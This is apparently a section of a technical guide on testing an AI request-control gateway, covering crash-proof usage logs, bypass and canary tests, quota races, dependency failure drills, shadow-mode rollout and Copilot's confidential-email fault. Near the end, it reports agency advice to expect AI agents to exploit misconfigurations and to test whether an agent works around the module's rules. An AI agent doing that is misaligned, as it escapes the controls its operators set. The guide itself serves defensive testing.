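Redaction code can cause an outage. In September, a credential-masking step in LiteLLM made the record of failed attempts roughly double in size with every retry. When one customer's provider kept failing while the Redis database was also unreachable, one process grew to 61 GB of memory and callers received thousands of errors. Limiting the size of each log entry before building it prevents this.

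### Usage records that survive a crash

A company needs a record of every request so that it can check the provider's bill, rebuild its spending counters and trace a stolen key. PayPal's original in-memory queue could not guarantee a complete record. The missing records came from busy periods and interrupted requests, which an investigator is especially likely to ask about.

Sasidharan and colleagues replaced the queue with the access log of Envoy, their proxy, which works as follows:

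1. The control service attaches the caller, the model and the cost, using information already in memory, so the request does not wait.
2. Envoy writes one line for each request when it ends, including rejected requests. For responses still in progress, it also writes an entry every few seconds.
3. A separate program on the same machine collects the lines and sends them to a central log service, which passes them to a database.
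4. The database removes duplicates by request ID. The gateway generates the ID itself, so a caller cannot hide a request by reusing an old one.

Once Envoy has written a log line to the machine's disk, a gateway crash cannot erase it. The collecting program may send the same line twice after a failure. This is better than not sending it, because the database can remove a duplicate but cannot recreate a missing record.

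A crash can still lose the log lines that Envoy has not yet written, and the failure of a whole machine can lose a few seconds of lines that the collecting program has not yet sent. If one copy of the gateway handles 200 requests a second and writes every 5 seconds, a crash loses at most about 1,000 records. The entries for unfinished responses identify the caller but omit the token count, so after a crash the company has to estimate that usage from the provider's bill.

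PayPal ran the old and new systems side by side during the switch to compare their records. One Envoy setting silently discarded the information from the control service, which would have left the caller and cost columns empty. Only a test with a real copy of Envoy revealed the problem.

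## Testing the module before and after it goes live

Only testing can show whether a module runs the checks listed on its settings page. Tests should start with coverage, because even an accurate detector can't screen traffic that never reaches it.

| Step | Test | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage | Compare the module's records with bills and network logs, then try to bypass it | The cause of every gap, and a failed connection from each place tried |
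| 2. Screening | Send labelled test prompts through every route | The text that reached the provider's side |
| 3. Limits | Send bursts, cancelled streams and oversized files | The number admitted and the number the design allows |
| 4. Failures | Switch off each service the module depends on | The caller's error and whatever reached the provider's side |
| 5. Rollout | Run the rules without enforcing them, then on a small group | The requests they would have blocked, with a reviewed sample |

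Steps 2 to 4 work best with a simulated provider, a program that returns prepared answers. PayPal uses one to avoid provider fees in end-to-end tests, according to Sasidharan and colleagues. If the simulated provider also records everything it receives, that recording is better evidence of what the module let through than the module's own log, because the log may show that a card number was removed even though the same number went through in another field. A few tests still need the real provider, because a simulation will not reproduce its billing.

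### Comparing records with bills and network logs

Suppose providers bill a company for 10.0 billion tokens in a month and the module recorded 9.4 billion. The missing 600 million tokens, 6% of billed use, may have bypassed the module, but part of the gap often has another cause. The team should break it down by provider key, model and day. The result might look like this:

| Cause | Tokens | How the team confirmed it |
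|---|---|---|
| Batch jobs that the module counted as single uploads | 270 million | The provider lists them as batch use |
| Responses that callers cancelled | 110 million | The module's records for those requests stop early |
| Requests around midnight at the end of the month | 40 million | The module recorded them in the next month |
| Unknown | 180 million | All of it is under one key, at night |

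The unknown use is 1.8% of the bill and needs an investigation, since somebody may have stolen the key. The batch jobs also need attention, even though their cause is known, because the module never opened the files and so did not screen the prompts inside.

Totals can match even when there are errors for individual applications. For example, the module might overcount one application by 300 million tokens while another sends 300 million tokens without going through it. Comparing the counts for each key reveals both errors. A gap of 1% is still 100 million tokens, or roughly 400 MB of text, so this method finds regular bypassing but could miss the theft of a 100 MB database.

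Bills cover only the company's own accounts, so the team needs the firewall's logs to find personal accounts. Every connection to a model provider in those logs should come from the module. For a self-hosted model, the team can compare the number of requests in the model server's log with the number in the module's log.

Logs record only the routes that people have already used, so the team should also try to bypass the module. Testers can try to connect directly to a provider, and to an intermediary such as OpenRouter, from an office laptop, a cloud server and the system that builds the company's software. Each attempt should use a working key from a separate test account. If the key were invalid, the provider would refuse the request and the tester might not notice that the network route was open.

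### How many screening tests are enough

Labelled test prompts reveal missed items far more efficiently than real traffic does, because the team already knows which prompts contain sensitive data. In the earlier example of 100,000 prompts, the detector missed 260 sensitive prompts and correctly passed 95,452 harmless ones, so someone who read 1,000 of the passed prompts would find only about three misses.

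If a detector misses a share p of sensitive items, the chance that it catches all n independent test items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Tests with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three hundred tests without a miss therefore support the claim that the miss rate is below 1%. With one miss, the team would need about 475 tests to support the same claim, and with two misses about 630. The team should fix the number of tests in advance, or it may be tempted to stop when the result looks good.

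The bound holds only for data like the test data, so 300 English prompts are no evidence of how well the detector works on Polish ones. If the team spreads 300 prompts evenly over ten languages and the detector misses none, the result supports a miss rate below 1% for that mixture but only below about 10% for each language. The tests must also be independent. Three hundred card numbers pasted into the same sentence test the number pattern well, but in only one context.

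A module with three routes, four file types, three languages and five kinds of sensitive data has 180 combinations. Running 300 tests on each takes 54,000 prompts. The tests would finish in 18 minutes at 50 checks a second, the speed that *Persona Guardrail* reported for one accelerator, but writing that many realistic and varied prompts is harder than running them.

The team can save much of that work by first testing each combination with one obvious item, such as a valid test card number. If the module never screens spreadsheets sent through the batch route, a single prompt will reveal it. Estimating a detector's error rate takes hundreds of prompts, so the team can reserve that testing for the combinations where a leak would do the most harm.

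Each test item should be a canary, a value that appears in only one prompt. The team can then search for it in the simulated provider's recording, the module's logs and the monitoring system, and the location of any copy shows which route leaked. Dragos used the same idea to test outside providers. To test response screening, the team can have the simulated provider split a sixteen-digit card number between two chunks at each of the 15 possible places, which would expose a detector that checks chunks separately.

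The module also needs testing on harmless prompts, especially ones that contain order numbers, public addresses or people's names that are also town names. If 20 of 1,000 harmless prompts cause alarms, the false-positive rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. For 97,400 harmless prompts a month, that is about 1,170 to 3,020 false alarms, so a company needs a larger sample to plan staff time.

People who adjust the detector should not see all the test prompts. If they tune its rules until it handles every prompt correctly, the test results will overstate how well it performs on new data. Keeping a third of the prompts hidden until the final test avoids this.

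### Testing limits under load

A quota test has to send requests faster than a person could. The token bucket in the earlier example has room for 60 requests and refills at one a second. If the tester sends 300 short requests within two seconds, at most 62 should pass. The tester should then spread the same burst over four copies of the module. If 248 pass, each copy is keeping its own bucket.

Smaller errors come from races between copies of the module. To find them, the tester can set the refill rate to zero, leave an allowance of 100 requests and send 1,000 at once. If 103 are accepted, two copies are sometimes using the same remaining request in the allowance. Races are intermittent, so the tester should repeat the test many times. A module that deliberately counts in batches will also exceed the limit, but the excess should stay within what its designers accepted.

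A test of cancelled streams can have the simulated provider send 1,000 tokens at 100 a second and the caller disconnect after five seconds. A hundred such requests should use about 50,000 tokens of quota. If the quota does not change, the module deducts usage only when a response finishes. If it falls by 100,000, the module may have kept the provider connection open after the caller left, or failed to refund the unused reservation. The simulated provider's record of when each connection closed shows which of these happened.

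Size caps need a file one byte below the limit and another one byte above it, followed by files designed to cause trouble:

- a request whose header gives a false length
- a 10 MB compressed file that expands to 10 GB
- a short request that refers to a huge file uploaded earlier

The module should refuse all three without a sharp rise in memory use. During these tests, the tester should keep sending ordinary requests, because a module that correctly rejects a huge file may still delay other users' requests for ten seconds.

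### Switching off each dependency

PayPal's failure rules state in advance what should happen when each component breaks, so a tester can mark every drill as a pass or fail. A company without such rules should write them before it starts testing, because people otherwise tend to accept whatever the module does.

| What to break | What a safe design does | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in service | Refuses callers it cannot verify | Callers whose sign-in the module still remembers |
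| Counter database | Follows the chosen rule for each type of limit | Spending totals after the database returns |
| Screening model | Sends nothing that requires screening | A model that hangs instead of stopping |
| Policy server | Keeps the last working rules | That administrators can see the new rule is not yet in force |
| Log collector | Lets traffic continue and stores records locally | That every record arrives later, once |
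| Main provider | Returns an error or uses an approved backup | That the backup route has the same screening |

A test can confirm that the module failed closed by checking that the simulated provider recorded no requests. An error message to the caller is not proof, because the module may have sent the prompt and then failed while handling the answer.

A slow service is often a harder test than a stopped one. When a screening model stops, the connection fails immediately and the module follows its failure rule. When the model takes 30 seconds to answer, a time limit somewhere in the system takes effect and may by default let the prompt through, as Grafana's guards do after five seconds. The team should run these drills under a normal load, since waiting requests can fill the module's memory.

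Staff need drills too. A manager can report that someone has used a canary key and then measure how long the team takes to disable the real key next to it. The timing should end only when a test with the old key fails. LiteLLM's staff noted in May that they needed to revoke a leaked key, but it still worked in October.

### Introducing rules in stages

A new rule should start in shadow mode, which records the rule's decisions without enforcing them. PayPal's gateway always tracks usage and has a separate switch for enforcement, so turning a rule on does not change how the gateway measures usage.

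A trial calculation is quicker for budgets because the spending data already exists. Suppose that on the 20th an administrator drafts a limit of $200 a month, and 1,080 of 12,000 developers have already spent more than that this month. The rule would block 9% of developers as soon as it took effect. The administrator can raise the limit or start it next month. Neither a trial calculation nor shadow mode can predict how people will behave once they know about the limit.

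Shadow mode also leaves sensitive data unprotected, so any existing screening rule should stay in force during the trial. It cannot show whether redaction spoils answers, because the model still receives the original text. The team has to test that separately by running the same tasks with and without redaction and comparing the results.

After shadow mode, PayPal can try new models and budgets in pilots, which have end dates and a small number of user groups. Each pilot can be set separately to off, shadow or enforced. Groups under the same manager can have increasing spending limits. If the limits are $100, $250 and $500, an engineer who receives an exception to the $100 limit moves to the $250 limit and still has a cap.

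The module should warn people before it blocks them. PayPal's administrators choose the share of a budget that triggers a warning, typically 90%, and the gateway emails a person once when they cross it, however many requests follow. Screening can likewise start with a few weeks in which employees see a warning but can continue. The share of warnings they dismiss as wrong gives an early estimate of the false alarm rate, although some people will dismiss correct warnings.

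When a company replaces its rules, it can run the old and new versions side by side. PayPal did this when it moved its policies to a new decision engine. An automated test suite checked that both engines made identical decisions, in every combination of engine and enforcement setting. Other tests checked that updated rules loaded correctly. Identical decisions were the right target because PayPal wanted to change the software but keep the policy.

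A new detector's decisions should differ from the old one's, and reviewers can compare the two by reading only the prompts on which they disagree. Suppose both detectors flag the same 2,000 of 100,000 prompts, the old one alone flags 150, and the new one alone flags 400. Reviewers then read 550 prompts instead of 2,550. This comparison won't reveal sensitive prompts that both detectors missed, so reviewers still need the labelled tests.

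### The rule that Microsoft 365 Copilot did not apply

In the Copilot fault described earlier, Microsoft's assistant summarised confidential emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders because the policy that excluded them was switched on but not applied. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent emails presumably included whole threads, and therefore text from incoming messages.

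Microsoft began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault on February 3, according to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. The fault had existed for at least 13 days by then, since Microsoft later dated it to January 21, though The Stack could not establish whether that was when it began or when customers first reported it. On February 19, Microsoft was still monitoring the fix as it reached the remaining customers. Microsoft's first alert had described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which an administrator could easily have read as a complaint about quality.

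Microsoft told The Stack that its data protection policies had "remained intact", but acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the emails. A stored policy can be intact while the code that applies it skips two folders, so a review of the settings would have found nothing wrong.

A simple test would have found the fault. Office 365 for IT Pros applied a confidential label to a message about an invented "Project Bunny", sent it, then asked Copilot to search for the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Microsoft had already fixed the fault for that account, so the test confirmed the repair.

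An administrator can turn this into a daily check by placing a labelled and an unlabelled message in each folder, each with a different invented name, and asking Copilot about every name. If Copilot cannot find the unlabelled message, its search is not working in that folder, so failing to find the labelled one does not show that the control works. This check would have caught the problem in Sent Items and Drafts on the first day.

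The test messages should also vary in age. Microsoft's 2025 preview of the email rule covered only emails sent on or after January 1 of that year. It also had no alerts, audit records or policy simulation, so administrators could not run the rule in shadow mode or look up its decisions afterwards. The obvious way to check the rule was to ask Copilot directly.

### What official guidance asks for

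The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security controls for government systems, which many companies also use. Two of the controls apply directly to a request control module. SC-7(10) calls for the organisation to prevent data from being copied out and to run exfiltration tests as often as it chooses. Canary prompts and attempts to bypass the module are tests of this kind. SC-7(18) requires that the failure of a boundary device, such as an application gateway, does not release information without authorisation. The failure drills provide evidence that the module meets this requirement.

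Another control in the catalogue, SI-6, requires organisations to verify that their security functions work. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, adds that these checks must run at system startup or restart, on an authorised user's command, and at least monthly, according to Cloudaware's *SI-6 Security and Privacy Function Verification (M)(H)*. Administrators and security staff must receive an alert when a check fails.

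A month between tests is too long for a control that protects live data. If the Copilot fault had begun the day after a monthly test, Microsoft would have logged it before the next test. A canary test takes seconds and can run every hour. The full set of labelled prompts can run monthly and after any change to the module, the detector or a provider's interface.

The most recent guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026), is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It recommends routing any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway, testing controls with both people and AI systems before deployment, and running drills for detection, response and recovery. One of its ten practices is to validate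 and secure the monitors themselves.

The agencies also advise organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. A tester should therefore give an agent a task that the module's rules make difficult and see whether it finds another way to complete it. The agencies would allow AI systems to do such testing only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems, so the test should run on an isolated copy of the module.

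NIST is also adapting its catalogue to AI, with planned versions for language-model assistants and for agents. Until those are final, a company can use the general controls and record which test provides the evidence for each.

### What to measure after launch

An average for the whole company can hide a failure in one application, so the team should calculate these measures for each application and route:

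| Measure | How to calculate it | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate | Blocked requests divided by all requests | A jump suggests a faulty rule; a fall to zero may mean that a detector has stopped |
| Appeals upheld | Blocks that a reviewer reversed, divided by appeals decided | A high share suggests a threshold that is too low |
| Checks that never ran | Requests sent to a provider without a record of each required check | Any number above zero needs an explanation |
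| Added delay | Time to the last chunk, minus the provider's own time | A rise at the 99th percentile often appears before requests start to fail |
| Unexplained billed use | Billed tokens minus recorded tokens, after known causes | Bypassing, a stolen key or a counting error |
| Unclassified fields | Parts of a request that the module does not recognise | A provider has changed its interface |

Counting the checks that never ran would reveal a fault like Copilot's, provided the count comes from two separate records. Suppose the proxy's log contains 2,000,000 requests that required screening and the detector's log contains 1,998,600 completed checks. The other 1,400 requests went out unscreened, but they are only 0.07% of the total, too few to change the block rate noticeably.

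PayPal counts unclassified fields because providers keep adding fields to their interfaces. Its software build also fails if a known field has no classification, so an engineer has to decide how to handle it. A new field could let sensitive data past screening, since it may carry text that no detector reads.

Employees who can finish the task another way rarely appeal, so few appeals does not mean that the blocks were correct. A reviewer should also check a random sample of blocks that nobody appealed. If reviewers uphold 40% of appeals but find only 10% of the sampled blocks wrong, the sample is the better guide to the detector's accuracy, and the appeals show which mistakes delay employees most.
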